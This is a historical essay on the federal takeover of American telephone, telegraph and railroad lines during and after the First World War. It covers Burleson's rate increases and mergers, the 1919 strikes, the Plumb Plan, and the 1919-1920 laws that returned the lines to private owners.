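Lewis seems to have hoped for something more ambitious. A rate expert for the state of Georgia left a meeting in Washington with the impression that Lewis wanted to put telephone offices in federal buildings and eventually make postmasters the local managers. But on 1 August Burleson ordered everyone at the companies to continue their work as before, and the Bell System kept its own managers throughout.

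Burleson had summoned Vail to Washington on 29 July, and many people expected him to fire Vail. On the way, Vail told two colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. Janson and Yoo recount that Burleson expected a man like the average railroad president, an autocrat who cared only about profits and his salary. Vail instead offered AT&T's full cooperation and told Burleson to set whatever compensation he liked. Burleson came to treat him as a confidential adviser on all telephone matters. This account comes from Vail's biographer, who had reason to flatter him, but Burleson's private letters to Vail are just as warm.

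In December 1918 Burleson gave day-to-day control, effective 1 January 1919, to an operating board made up entirely of industry executives. Union Bethell, AT&T's first vice president, was chairman. F. A. Stevenson also came from AT&T and G. M. Yorke came from Western Union, while A. F. Adams represented the independents. The board met at AT&T's headquarters, 195 Broadway in New York. In March Bethell added five department heads for the Bell lines, all of whom held the corresponding jobs at AT&T. AT&T paid their salaries and Bethell's.

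Unlike McAdoo, Burleson let executives keep their company jobs while they worked for the government. Bethell remained an AT&T vice president in charge of its long-distance lines. One of his first acts as chairman was to tell the Bell companies to keep buying equipment from their usual suppliers.

The Wire Control Board could not supervise the companies closely. In February 1919 H. B. Thayer, an AT&T vice president, passed on to Vail gossip from a colleague just back from Washington that Lewis had effectively returned to his job at the Tariff Commission, Koons was avoiding telephone work, and important papers lay untouched on Lamar's desk. This account is secondhand, but the Federal Communications Commission's staff also concluded that the board had too much to do. They found that Bell's officers were free to act as they chose and got practically everything important they asked for, with the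 possible exception of Vail's wish to put all the wires under one organization. Nathan Kingsbury, another AT&T vice president, later told Congress that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

The independents were less comfortable under federal control. There were more than 8,000 of them, too many for the operating board to deal with individually, so Adams relied on F. B. MacKinnon, an officer of their trade association, and a network of district supervisors. Thayer heard that the smaller companies wanted their property back and were complaining that Bell had swallowed them up. In April Burleson released companies with yearly revenue of $10,000 or less from direct supervision. They had to keep charging the federal rates for long-distance calls and installations, give up any claim to compensation, and get his approval before building lines that duplicated another company's.

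### Consolidation

Burleson did have one firm policy of his own, which was to merge competing systems. On 7 August 1918 he announced that federal control would "undoubtedly" lead to consolidation wherever possible, and that companies already negotiating mergers could continue. A week later he ordered them to hurry. He told competitors with no such plans to draw some up if the public clearly wanted a merger and they could agree on fair and lawful terms. Until then they had to cooperate on new construction to avoid duplicating each other's plant.

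Burleson appointed two men to investigate and negotiate the mergers. George Robinson was president of an independent company in the Midwest, and Kingsbury had promised the Justice Department in a 1913 letter that AT&T would stop buying its direct competitors. Burleson eventually approved 34 consolidations of competing telephone systems.

He also tried to help independents that stayed separate. In November he announced that he would order long-distance companies to connect with any local company that had no long-distance lines, if an investigation showed this was practicable. Janson and Yoo point out that this departed from the usual legal rule, under which a company had to serve the public but not its rivals.

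Burleson gave the telegraph companies less choice. His November order to operate as one system required every telegraph office, from 1 December, to accept every class of message that any of them handled. He also introduced a night message, which operators sent by wire and the receiving office put in the mail. A letter across the country could take four or five days and a telegram cost a dollar, while a night message cost about half as much as a telegram. This was one of the few times he made real use of his department's control of both the wires and the mail.

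The worst fight was over the Atlantic cables. Western Union's chief rival there was the Commercial Cable Company, run by Clarence Mackay, whose companies also owned Postal Telegraph. In December 1918, weeks after the armistice, Burleson insisted that the "present emergency" required a single management for both cable systems. Mackay refused, so Burleson transferred management of the cables from Mackay's executives to the president of Western Union. When the executives continued to resist, Burleson removed the company's officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role in March 1919 and put Adams, of the operating board, in charge.

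Burleson's practical argument for this was that one of the cable systems had recently broken down, and he wanted to be able to send traffic over either company's cables when that happened. But an agreement to carry each other's messages during breakdowns would have met much of that need without removing anyone. The takeover also brought the government no revenue. The Wire Control Board doubted that it had a legal claim to money earned at the foreign ends, so Burleson let the cable companies keep all their net revenue.

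### Installation charges and telephone rates

Vail had worried that federal control would make it impossible to raise capital for new lines. Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, reportedly told him to cheer up, saying, "It's your salvation." Carlton predicted that the government would raise Vail's rates for him.

The first increase came four weeks after the takeover. From 1 September 1918, new subscribers had to pay an installation charge, which AT&T had long wanted. The charge was $5 for service costing up to $2 a month, $10 for service costing up to $4, and $15 for more expensive service. For a household on a $2 line, this equaled two and a half months' service.

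Officials and executives gave different reasons for the charge. Burleson wrote in his report of October 1919 that it had been a military measure to save labor and materials, with no commercial purpose. Kingsbury agreed that it was mainly meant to discourage new orders. Koons told Congress that it also spared settled subscribers from paying for people who moved often. Burleson's original order gave both reasons, which supports Koons's account. There was a real wartime shortage, but the charge continued after it ended. From 1 December Burleson cut the charge to $3.50 for an ordinary line and justified it as a fair share of the cost of connecting a new customer.

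On 13 December, after persistent lobbying by Vail, Burleson raised long-distance rates by about 20 percent, starting on 21 January 1919. Janson and Yoo estimate that this was worth about $10 million to AT&T. The order also replaced a patchwork of local tariffs with one national schedule based on distance. The price depended on the kind of call and the time of day. For example, a three-minute call over 150 miles cost:

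| Type of call | Price |
|---|---|
| To a telephone number, daytime | $1.00 |
| To a particular person, daytime | $1.25 |
| To a telephone number, 8:30 p.m. to midnight | $0.50 |
| To a telephone number, midnight to 4:30 a.m. | $0.25 |

A caller who asked for a particular person and could not reach them paid only a small fee, 25 cents in this case.

The night discounts made good economic sense because a telephone company has to build enough lines for its busiest hours, and most of them stand idle at night. If some callers wait until the evening, the company can carry more calls without building more lines. Janson and Yoo call the discounts an early example of peak-load pricing, though Burleson acknowledged that the telegraph companies had developed the idea.

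Janson and Yoo also trace the American policy of universal telephone service to Burleson's effort to run the telephones like the mail. He did describe long-distance service as "available to all Americans, at all times, everywhere." But the new rates depended on distance, unlike the price of a stamp, so they did little to make calls cheaper for people in remote places. State regulators doubted that uniform pricing suited local service. The chairman of Wisconsin's commission said that serving a telephone cost more in a city than in the country, so a single national rate could overcharge rural customers.

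Local rates went up next. On 17 March 1919 the operating board recommended a long list of increases for the Bell companies, which Thayer valued at about $20 million a year. Burleson approved them two days later, too quickly to have checked the detailed schedules himself. Increases for individual subscribers could be modest. In Vandalia, Illinois, where the board had approved new rates in February, a private business line rose from $2.50 to $3.00 a month and a private home line from $1.50 to $1.75. Janson and Yoo put the total value of Burleson's rate increases at roughly $50 million.

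Burleson also raised telegraph rates by 20 percent that spring. Mackay replied that Postal Telegraph had earned as much in six months as the government was allowing it for a whole year, and that he would gladly keep the old rates if Burleson let him run his own company. Burleson answered that other prices had doubled, and that a telegraph company could charge less by avoiding unprofitable towns and government messages, which he said brought in only half of what they cost to handle. Postal may well have been able to manage on the old rates, but that didn't show that Western Union could, with its much larger network.

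### The strikes of 1919

Federal control did not prevent the telegraph strike that the government had feared, and telephone operators went on strike as well.

Burleson disliked unions. He had told Congress in July 1918 that employees of a government wire system should be loyal only to the government, and that no outside organization should influence them. In September he appointed a committee to study wages and working conditions. It included Bethell, MacKinnon, two federal officials and Julia O'Connor, who represented the organized telephone workers. The next month he denied rumors that the government wanted employees to join unions, and promised to treat union and nonunion workers alike.

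In April 1919 the telephone operators of New England went on strike, disrupting service in five states. Burleson said that a strike against the government was "not permissible" and that he could not raise wages just because employees demanded it. He warned Wilson that giving in would encourage more strikes. He also sent Wilson an estimate that extending the Boston operators' demands to every operator in the country, which the strikers were not asking for, would cost Bell almost $40 million a year and the independents almost $12 million. By comparison, Bell spent about $97 million on handling calls during the year of federal control.

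Wages in New England rose. The Federal Communications Commission's documents list additional telephone rates there from 1 May, which Burleson approved to cover higher pay. The timing suggests that the strike led to the raise.

When Burleson blamed higher wages for the increase in telegraph rates, union telegraphers in Washington called this an insult and blamed inefficient management. They were already voting on a national strike. A separate association of Western Union employees complained that Sunday work no longer earned time and a half. The Commercial Telegraphers' Union went on strike on 11 June.

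Federal control made these disputes harder to settle in one respect. A private company could treat a strike as a negotiation over money, but Burleson saw it as a challenge to the government's authority. He also had to keep the deficit down, so he had the same reason as any employer to resist raises.

### The deficit

Burleson's final accounts, from February 1921, cover all the telephone and telegraph companies except Postal Telegraph:

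| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 493.2 |
| Operating expenses, depreciation and taxes | 416.4 |
| Income left | 76.8 |
| Compensation owed to the companies | 89.2 |
| Shortfall | 12.4 |
| Interest and administration | 0.7 |
| Total deficit | 13.1 |

The deficit was 2.7 percent of revenue. On the large railroads in 1919, the shortfall was 7.5 percent.

Most of the money went to Bell. AT&T calculated that the government owed it $13.4 million, then settled for $9.3 million. Janson and Yoo describe the other $4 million as a debt that AT&T forgave, but the concession looks smaller in Vail's letter proposing the settlement, because more than $2.5 million of it was for two items that AT&T might not have been entitled to claim under the contract.

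Kingsbury said the loss occurred because the government "could not get the rates up as soon as the expenses went up." He reported that wages had risen by about half during the war and that copper had cost twice as much in 1917 as in 1914. Borrowing for expansion was also more expensive, at nearly 7 percent interest, and each new telephone required about $150 in capital.

Burleson agreed that rates had lagged but blamed the state officials who sued to block increases. He claimed there would have been no deficit without the lawsuits, but the available figures do not support him. According to Janson and Yoo, the injunctions blocked $16 million of the increases. If that is a yearly figure, blocking the whole amount from 21 January until the end of federal control would have cost only about $8 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the rates on 2 June.

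Burleson's delay in raising rates probably mattered more. In September 1918 two economists working for him, Henry Adams and David Friday, forecast Bell's income for the following year. Bell needed $40 million to pay its usual dividend, and they expected it to have about $35 million at existing rates with normal wage increases. If wages rose by another 10 percent, it would have less than $20 million, but a 10 percent increase in rates would raise this to $50 million. Burleson had these figures a month before he signed the contract that guaranteed Bell's dividends, but he did not raise long-distance rates until January or approve the general increase in local rates until March.

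He may have hesitated because people expected government telephones to be cheaper. In July he had promised to provide the service "at the least cost to the people," and lower rates were one of the main attractions of public ownership. He had also told companies to keep taking their rate requests to the state commissions, but the commissions were waiting for him to act. A Georgia commissioner told Bell's lawyers in August that he would rather not schedule a hearing until he heard from Washington.

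Bell had been campaigning for rate increases of about 10 percent since 1917, and Vail insisted that the states would have granted them if the government had not taken control. That is possible, but the states had been granting increases slowly and one at a time. Federal control delayed Bell's increases by a few months and then brought them to most of the country at once. The delay also explains only part of the deficit, because the deficit's size depended on the generous depreciation allowance in Bell's contract.

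Service was getting worse despite the higher prices. Koons and MacKinnon both blamed a labor shortage, as many workers had gone into the Army. John and Laborie (2019), in *'Circuits of Victory'*, report that Bell and the independents supplied almost a third of the men and women in the Army Signal Corps, which grew to more than 55,000. Burleson was therefore running the network at home without some of its best people. Bell's engineers won wide praise for the telephone network they helped the corps build in France. John and Laborie argue that this success made private management look better and government ownership less attractive.

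### Burleson, Vail and the return of monopoly

Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from less than half in 1907 to 80 percent by 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson was a major cause of this return to dominance and that neither of historians' two usual explanations is sufficient. Some historians consider the telephone a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve the market more cheaply or usefully than several. Others blame the government for failing to use the antitrust laws against Vail.

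There is good evidence that telephone companies did not become cheaper to run as they grew. Before automatic switching, an operator connected each call by hand and could reach only about 10,000 lines. A bigger city needed more exchanges, expensive cables between them, and extra operators to pass calls from one to another. In government data from 1916, larger companies had higher costs per telephone. AT&T did not begin to install automatic switches until the 1920s, so the switches cannot explain its earlier growth.

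This weakens the argument from cost but doesn't refute it. The 1916 figures compare large systems with small ones, mostly in different places, so they don't settle whether one company could have served a city's customers for less than two did, without a second set of poles and wires. New customers also had a reason to join the larger system, because they could call more people on it.

Still, these advantages are mainly reasons for a town to have one telephone system, not for the same company to own the systems in thousands of towns. Wisconsin banned duplicate lines and required companies to connect with each other, and it still had about a thousand independent companies in 1919. Its chief regulator saw no need for further consolidation.

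The antitrust authorities deserve more blame than Janson and Yoo give them. The Justice Department had already loosened the Kingsbury Commitment twice before the takeover, and Vail did not need Burleson's encouragement to take advantage of the looser terms.

Burleson's direct contribution was also fairly small. He approved 34 mergers in a country with more than 8,000 independents, and some of the companies had begun negotiating before he took control. Bell's share was 64 percent in 1921, so about half of its recovery came later. The 34 mergers may have included some large city systems, which would make them more important, but they could not have restored the monopoly by themselves.

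Postmaster General Albert Burleson probably had more influence by making consolidation respectable. Less than five years after the Kingsbury Commitment, he ordered rival companies to combine. In May 1919 he urged Congress to let telephone companies merge with the ICC's approval. He had long favored a monopoly, so he was not simply following Vail's advice.

That makes Burleson an important ally of the Bell monopoly, but hardly more responsible for it than Vail. Vail had been buying competitors for a decade before the takeover, and his company had the money to continue afterwards. Janson and Yoo write elsewhere in the article that Burleson's policies "assisted and encouraged" Bell's return to monopoly, which fits the evidence better than calling him its main cause.

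## The campaign to keep federal control after the armistice

The fighting ended on 11 November 1918, but the government could keep control of the wires until the peace treaty, and of the railroads for up to twenty-one months after it. Extending control beyond those limits required a new law from Congress. Wilson could return the railroads at any time without one.

Over the next year, McAdoo asked for five more years of railroad control, the railroad unions asked the government to buy the lines and let employees help manage them, and a House committee chairman proposed buying the telephones. But according to Financial History, the patriotic spirit that had led managers, shippers, unions and the public to tolerate wartime restrictions disappeared once the fighting stopped.

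### McAdoo's five-year proposal

On 11 December 1918, shortly before he left office, McAdoo wrote to the chairmen of the Senate and House commerce committees to recommend extending federal control of the railroads to 1 January 1924. According to the Smithfield Herald's *Government Control of Roads for Five Years* (1918), his two main reasons were to give government operation a fair trial and to end the uncertainty about who would run the railroads.

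His best argument concerned investment. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, which quotes a newspaper article of January 1919, reports that the railroads had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 before the armistice. McAdoo had ordered this work as a war necessity, but he could no longer do that and would need the companies' cooperation to plan improvements for the whole network. Even if they agreed, he thought twenty-one months was too short to draw up and carry out such a plan. With five years, the railroads could build on the government's credit.

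Dixon believes McAdoo's real reason for proposing to extend federal control of the railroads to 1924 was to give it a fair trial. The Railroad Administration had run the lines only in wartime, and McAdoo wanted to see what unified control could do under normal conditions before the country chose a permanent policy. The extension would also keep the question out of the 1920 presidential campaign and reassure officers and employees who did not know whom they would be working for.

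Hines supported the proposal after he became Director General in January. According to Todd's *Public Ownership of Railroads* (1919), a statement to the Senate commerce committee, both men told Congress that if it would not grant the extension, the government should return the railroads almost immediately. They did not want to manage the lines for a year or two with no authority to plan ahead.

People disagreed about where five more years of federal control would lead. According to the headline of the January article, McAdoo expected the result to be private ownership. Albert Todd, who wanted the government to buy the railroads, called the proposal "practically an argument for Government ownership," and Dixon, who did not want the government to buy them, agreed.

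Dixon's reasoning was partly financial. The railroads already owed the government large sums for equipment and improvements, and after five more years they would owe more than they could repay on their own. The government would then have little choice but to take the property. Under the existing contracts, each company would keep receiving a fixed rent regardless of how its line performed, which had already weakened managers' incentives. Freight cars would stay scattered, and employees would lose their attachment to a particular company.

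This is a serious objection to the idea of a fair trial, because a trial is of little use if the country can no longer choose one of the options when it ends. But Dixon assumes that McAdoo's plan would have continued the old contracts, when Congress could have written new ones that rewarded efficiency and limited the debts.

But McAdoo was right about the alternative. Congress neither extended control nor ended it quickly, and the Railroad Administration spent 1919 on what Dixon calls the "thankless task" of holding the railroads together until they went back to their owners.

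Rising prices gave supporters of federal control another argument later in 1919. Robert Woolley, a member of the ICC, warned in October that private owners would need a rate increase of at least 25 percent and that consumers would pay much more than the railroads received, because manufacturers and merchants would add their own markups. He cited Hines's estimate that a $300 million increase in freight rates would add $1.5 billion to the cost of goods. This was a better reason to delay a rate increase, and perhaps cover the losses with taxes for a while, than to keep the railroads under federal control, since Congress could have subsidized private companies too.

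### The case for buying the railroads

Todd, a manufacturer and former congressman, was president of the Public Ownership League of America. In February 1919 he told the senators that the railroads were a natural monopoly, that state and federal regulation had never worked, and that a private monopoly was "abhorrent to democracy." He argued that a single public owner could run the lines for the general welfare and coordinate them with canals, merchant ships and the mail.

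He also argued that the purchase was practical because the government could keep control until the ICC finished valuing the railroads' property, then pay for it with bonds. Under the House bill he preferred, the ICC would base the price on the railroads' "actual and legitimate cost." Until it settled the price, the owners would receive 5 percent a year on its estimate of the railroads' value.

Todd said that two thirds of the world's countries had successful government railways and that none had permanently given them up. Even if he was right, this shows that public ownership tended to last, not that it gave shippers better service. His evidence of public demand in the United States was also thin. He presented petitions with 5,000 signatures and told the senators not to judge public opinion by the newspapers, because ordinary people had little voice in them.

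Supporters of public ownership disagreed on a plan. William Jennings Bryan, Wilson's former Secretary of State, wanted the states and the federal government to own the railroads jointly. Todd thought this would revive the old fight over states' rights. He agreed with most of the railroad employees' plan but complained that it gave employees two thirds of the board seats.

### The Plumb Plan

The employees' plan took its name from Glenn Plumb, a Chicago lawyer who represented the railroad brotherhoods. According to *Present Plan to House*, he first presented it to the Senate in February 1919. He returned in August to defend a bill that Representative Thetus Sims had introduced. Under Plumb's plan, the government would own the railroads' property and lease it to a corporation that the public, the managers and the workers controlled together. Plumb did not want politicians to run the railroads,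 and Dixon notes that he expected ordinary government operation to fail in a democracy.

The Commoner (1919), Bryan's newspaper, printed much of the bill. An Appraisement Board would first decide what to pay the owners. To find out how much they had really invested, it would compare the cost of building the railroads again, that cost less depreciation, and the estimated original cost. The Treasury would pay in cash or, if the owners agreed, in government bonds. Each year the operating corporation would pay an amount equal to 1 percent of the outstanding bonds into a fund to retire them.

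The National Railways Operating Corporation would have no shareholders and a 100-year charter. Fifteen directors would run it. The President would appoint five with the Senate's consent, including the chairman, and no more than three of these could belong to the same party. The operating officials would elect another five, and the remaining employees, known as classified employees, would elect the last five. After staggered first terms, directors would serve for ten years. Voters could recall the directors they had elected, and the President could remove his appointees for inability or misconduct.

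Dixon explains that the corporation would pay its expenses and fixed charges, then split any surplus equally between the government and the employees, with officials receiving twice the dividend of classified workers. If the government's half came to more than 5 percent of the corporation's revenue, the ICC would have to cut rates enough to absorb the surplus. On the large railroads' 1919 revenue of $5,184 million, a rate cut would have required a total surplus of more than $518 million. Boards with equal numbers of officials and workers would settle labor disputes, with an appeal to the directors.

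The bill also required the government to build a railroad extension if a district organized itself to pay for it through local taxes. The idea was that landowners whose property rose in value because of a railroad should help pay for it.

The plan's finances depended on the purchase price. If the government had paid $16 billion, one estimate of the network's worth before the takeover, and borrowed the money at 4 percent, it would have owed $640 million a year in interest and $160 million for the retirement fund, a total of $800 million. The large railroads earned an average of $905 million in the test period, which would have covered that sum. They earned only $516 million in 1919, so the corporation would have needed higher rates or help from taxpayers that year. On the same terms, the 1919 earnings would have supported a price of only about $10 billion. The plan's supporters hoped to pay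 less than the companies claimed, since they meant to buy only what the Plumb Plan League's *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919) called "legitimate private interests."

Opponents objected most to employee control. *The Plumb Plan* (1919), a Harvard Crimson editorial written after Plumb spoke at the university, praised his "excellent stump speech" but called government ownership, management by employees and government payment of deficits all "pernicious." A reader replied in the Crimson's *Another Side* (1919) that a board of fifteen would manage the railroads, not the employees. The reply was correct about the board but did not fully answer the objection, because people who worked for the railroads would elect ten of the fifteen directors.

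Sharing the surplus gave those employees only a weak reason to keep costs down. If the corporation raised wages by $10 million in a profitable year, the surplus would fall by $10 million and the employees' half of it by $5 million, leaving them $5 million better off as a group. In a year of losses they would have no dividend to lose. The officials had more reason to resist a raise for the classified workers, because it would reduce the officials' own dividends, and together with the public's directors they could outvote the workers. But nothing prevented officials and workers from agreeing to raise everyone's pay.

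Bryan objected to the board for a different reason. In testimony that The Commoner (1919) printed in October, he said he could not understand why about 20,000 officials should have as many directors as 2,000,000 other employees. Dividing the seats in proportion to numbers would have been more democratic, but it would have removed the officials' check on wages.

Dixon thought it foolish to dismiss the plan as "Sovietism" and judged it by how it was likely to work. He concluded that it would need more efficiency and public spirit from railroad employees than experience gave any reason to expect. No American railroad had tested this judgment, though the plan's incentives give it some support.

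The unions campaigned hard for the plan, and *Rail Chiefs for U. S. Ownership* reports Plumb's claim that eight million men supported it. Union leaders said they did not want to threaten a general strike and would call one only as a last resort. The American Federation of Labor, the main national union federation, approved the principle of government ownership and told its executive committee to cooperate with the railroad unions. Several farmers' organizations also endorsed the plan.

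Railroad Workers United, a present-day labor group, reports that 306,720 of the 308,186 railroad workers who voted in a referendum wanted the government to keep control. That is more than 99 percent of the votes, but only about a sixth of the 1.89 million people who worked on the railroads in 1919. Indifferent workers may not have voted. Even so, such a lopsided result makes it unlikely that union leaders had invented the demand.

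Dixon finds that the plan had almost no influence on Congress and never won the public support its backers expected.

### The attempt to buy the telephone lines

Supporters of postalization moved just as quickly after the armistice. On 13 December 1918 Representative John Moon, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House Post Office committee, introduced a resolution directing Burleson to negotiate contracts, subject to congressional approval, to buy "any or all telephone lines." Burleson had urged such a purchase in November.

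Wilson made probably the best short case for a national system in his message to Congress of 20 May 1919. He complained of confused and inconsistent rates and said the companies were not making full use of the available technology (Wilson 1919). He wanted telephone and telegraph service to reach the whole country as reliably as the mail did, at rates "as uniform and intelligible." But he did not say that the government had to own the wires to achieve this, and in the same message he promised to return them.

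Moon's committee had abandoned the purchase months earlier. It held hearings in January and reported on the 29th, less than seven weeks after he introduced the resolution. In the report, which Janson and Yoo quote, the committee acknowledged that many members wanted a longer period of government control but said that the majority favored returning the lines on 31 December 1919. The majority may have been offering Burleson several extra months, because under the 1918 resolution control would end with the peace treaty, which Wilson hoped to have by the spring.

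By late May, Congress was discussing only how to return the wires to their owners. The Senate commerce committee held a hearing on 29 May, and its House counterpart heard witnesses on four days between 30 May and 5 June. These hearings were about "relinquishment" and "return," whereas the titles of the January hearings and report had referred to government control or its "extension."

Burleson still wanted to keep control of the wires, but his written statement to the House committee focused on what should happen after he gave them up. He warned that high wages and prices would outlast federal control, and he asked Congress to let telephone and telegraph companies buy one another, merge, or pool traffic and facilities, as long as the ICC approved. He said this would prevent "wasteful competition" and the expense of duplicate lines. His proposal would have preserved, under private owners,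 much of the consolidation he had wanted from government ownership.

John Koons, his chief assistant, did not oppose the return when he testified. Representative Aswell, who had sponsored the original resolution, had already said that he owed his constituents and Congress an apology "if government control means increase in rates."

### The owners, shippers and state commissions

The railroad executives wanted their property back without the old rules. By December 1918, according to the Smithfield Herald, they were asking permission to pool their resources. The Association of Railway Executives later proposed that the federal government charter all interstate railroads, allow them to merge voluntarily and take over rate regulation from the states. It wanted the law to require rates high enough to cover expenses, provide a fair return on the value of the property and attract new capital. A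 new Federal Transportation Board would tell the ICC how much revenue the railroads needed.

The National Association of Owners of Railroad Securities represented mainly bondholders, such as insurance companies, trust companies and savings banks. Dixon calls it the first organized attempt by railroad creditors to influence national railroad policy. The bondholders felt railroad executives were not paying enough attention to their interests. Railroads usually replaced old bonds with new ones instead of paying them off, so bondholders depended on a railroad's earnings for as long as it stayed in business. Dixon thinks this entitled them to a say, and he credits them and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with most of the rate formula that Congress eventually adopted.

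The Chamber organized a National Transportation Conference to represent shippers and other businesses. Its members had supported the wartime takeover, but they now wanted private operation under stronger federal regulation. The ICC took no position on ownership in December 1918, but it later told Congress that government ownership or operation "would not be wise or best at this time." It recommended that Congress allow more pooling and mergers and give the commission power over minimum rates and the sale of securities.

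Many opponents of government operation wanted to keep parts of it, especially the shared terminals and equipment. They thought Congress could let private companies cooperate under supervision. Supporters of federal control could answer that the companies had not cooperated fully in 1917, but the law had discouraged cooperation at the time.

State governments had more to fear from the executives' plan. Federal control had taken away their power over local railroad rates, and the executives wanted to make that loss permanent. The Commoner's *The Railway Magnates Plan* (1918) warned that private operation would bring a new effort "to rob the states of all authority over the railroads." It noted that the Republicans had proposed exclusive federal regulation in 1916.

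The state commissions had a clearer interest in getting the telephones returned. Charles Elmquist, who led their national association, told the House committee that state commissions set telephone rates in forty-five states. The Supreme Court upheld Burleson's control of those rates on 2 June, midway through the hearings. Carl Jackson, chairman of Wisconsin's commission, wanted Congress to return the wires without passing Burleson's merger law. J. A. Pratt, who spoke for Wisconsin telephone companies, complained that the Post Office had done more than anything else in the past twelve years to weaken the state's faith in regulation of any kind.

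AT&T had prospered under Burleson but still wanted its property back. On 19 May Vail and the president of the independents' trade association jointly asked Congress to return the lines. F. B. MacKinnon, who had helped supervise the independents during federal control, repeated the request at the hearings. The independents wanted to resume their own business plans after months of taking orders from Washington.

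AT&T and the state commissions agreed that the lines should be returned, but they disagreed about who should set rates afterwards. AT&T wanted to keep, at least for a time, the rates it had gained under federal control. Nathan Kingsbury told the committee that the company had to keep building and had installed 168,000 telephones in the first three months of 1919. At his estimate of $150 each, they required about $25 million in new capital. AT&T's payroll had also risen from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million. Kingsbury said that if Congress returned the lines without a law to protect the company's revenue, AT&T could not raise rates in time to avoid serious losses.

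### Why railroad and telegraph workers disagreed

The railroad unions had made gains in pay, hours and influence under federal control, and they expected private managers to try to reverse some of them. The Plumb Plan would have protected those gains by giving employees a permanent place in management.

Telephone and telegraph workers had dealt with Burleson, who was far less sympathetic. Joseph Hayes, the president of the Association of Western Union Employees, told the House committee that his members, "unlike the railroad workers, are very much committed to private control." They had lost their extra pay for Sunday work, and their maximum raise had fallen from 15 to 10 percent. Hayes thought Western Union had been willing to deal fairly with his members.

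Janson and Yoo take this as evidence that the operators' unions in general wanted the wires returned. That conclusion is probably too broad. Hayes's association was separate from the Commercial Telegraphers' Union, which Western Union had fought before the takeover. That union's members had good reason to dislike Burleson and went on strike within a week of the hearings, but they had little reason to trust Western Union.

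The contrast between railroad and wire workers suggests that workers cared more about how their employer treated them than about whether it was public or private. If the Postmaster General had bargained as McAdoo did, he might have won the wire workers' support for government ownership.

### Wilson's decision

Wilson gave the supporters of federal control little help. In his annual message of December 1918, he admitted that he had no solution to the railroad problem. He said only that returning the lines under the old conditions would be a disservice to the country and the owners, and that he was ready to release them once there was a satisfactory plan. Dixon reads the message as a rejection of permanent nationalization, although Wilson asked Congress for advice and ruled nothing out.

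McAdoo sent his letter nine days later. Todd reports that McAdoo had indicated that Wilson consented to the five-year request, but also that Wilson endorsed no plan and left the matter to Congress. Both could be true if Wilson was willing to let McAdoo test opinion but not to commit himself. Wilson then spent most of the next several months at the peace conference in Paris.

The Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1918, and the new Congress met on 19 May 1919. Wilson announced in his message to Congress the next day that he would return the railroads at the end of the year. He gave no reason for that date. He could not yet name a date for the wires because he was too far from the administrative details, but he promised to return them as soon as he could without confusion.

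In the same message, Wilson called for "the genuine democratization of industry" and said that workers had a right to take part in every decision that directly affected their welfare. The railroad unions could find much of the principle behind the Plumb Plan in that passage. But Wilson expected employers and workers to arrange this mostly through voluntary agreement rather than legislation, and he had just promised to return the railroads to their owners.

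Republicans were unimpressed by Wilson's message. *Senators Somewhat Caustic* (1919) reports that Senator Reed Smoot of Utah found nothing new in it, and that Senator Lawrence Sherman of Illinois said Wilson had better stay in Paris if he had nothing else to recommend. They were not demanding that Wilson keep the railroads. Two Republicans, Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa and Representative John Esch of Wisconsin, took the lead in writing bills for private operation.

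The May announcement put the Plumb Plan's supporters at a disadvantage before Sims introduced their bill. They had to get a law through a Republican Congress before the end of the year, while the owners could wait for Wilson to keep his promise.

The House passed Esch's bill for returning the railroads on 17 November 1919, and the Senate passed Cummins's very different bill on 20 December. On 24 December Wilson postponed the return to 1 March 1920, which gave Congress about two more months to agree on the terms.

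## The laws that returned the lines, and what stayed changed

Congress returned the telephone and telegraph lines with a short law in July 1919. It did not pass the law returning the railroads, which ran to more than forty pages, until February 1920. The telephone companies could go back to the state commissions that had regulated them before the war, but hardly anyone wanted the railroads to go back to the rules of 1917, so Congress had to agree on new ones first.

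### The return of the wires

By June 1919 the two houses disagreed only about when to return the wires. According to Janson and Yoo, the Senate commerce committee proposed returning them within sixty days of the law's enactment. The House committee preferred midnight on the last day of the month in which Wilson signed it. Both houses accepted the House wording on 27 June. Wilson signed the law on 11 July, and federal control ended at midnight on 31 July.

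The law kept Burleson's rate increases in force for up to four months, so AT&T did not have to win them back from dozens of state commissions at once. This was part of what Kingsbury had asked for. Congress postponed Burleson's proposal on mergers. On 30 July Burleson wrote to thank Vail for his help and wished him "many years of health and happiness." In their 1920 platform, Republicans boasted of having taken the wires away from an incompetent Democratic administration, although before the Republican Congress acted, Wilson had already promised to return them.

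### The Esch and Cummins bills

The House passed Esch's railroad bill by 203 votes to 115, and the Senate passed Cummins's by 46 to 30. Both bills returned the railroads to their owners and strengthened the ICC, but Cummins's would have changed the industry much more. It would have forced the railroads to merge into a few dozen large systems, made railroad strikes illegal, set a rate of return for the ICC to aim for, and taken part of the profits of the most successful lines. Esch's bill allowed mergers without requiring them and left the ICC to judge the level of rates much as before. It relied on boards of employers and employees to settle labor disputes and did not ban strikes.

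A conference committee from both houses worked on a compromise until 18 February 1920. The compromise kept Cummins's rule on rates and his provision for claiming high profits. The ICC would still draw up a plan of mergers, but no railroad would have to take part. The committee dropped the ban on strikes and gave labor disputes to a new federal board that could not enforce its decisions. The House accepted the compromise by 250 votes to 150 and the Senate by 47 to 17. Wilson signed it on 28 February, two days before the railroads were due to return to their owners.

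### The first six months

The *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control of the railroads at 12:01 a.m. on 1 March 1920. It kept the 1916 clause that Wilson had used to take them, so a later president could do the same in another war.

Congress also tried to ease the return to private control. Until 1 September, no railroad could cut wages below the level the government had set or lower a rate without the ICC's approval. In return, the government guaranteed the income of each railroad that accepted the terms by 15 March. For the six months to 1 September, the guarantee was half the yearly rent the railroad had received under federal control. A railroad whose rent had been $12 million a year was guaranteed $6 million. If it earned $4 million, the Treasury paid it $2 million. If it earned $7 million, it owed the Treasury $1 million, unless it needed the money for interest and other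 fixed charges.

The ICC limited how much maintenance a railroad could count as an expense during the six-month guarantee. Without that limit, a railroad could have repaired years of neglect in those months and had the Treasury pay for it.

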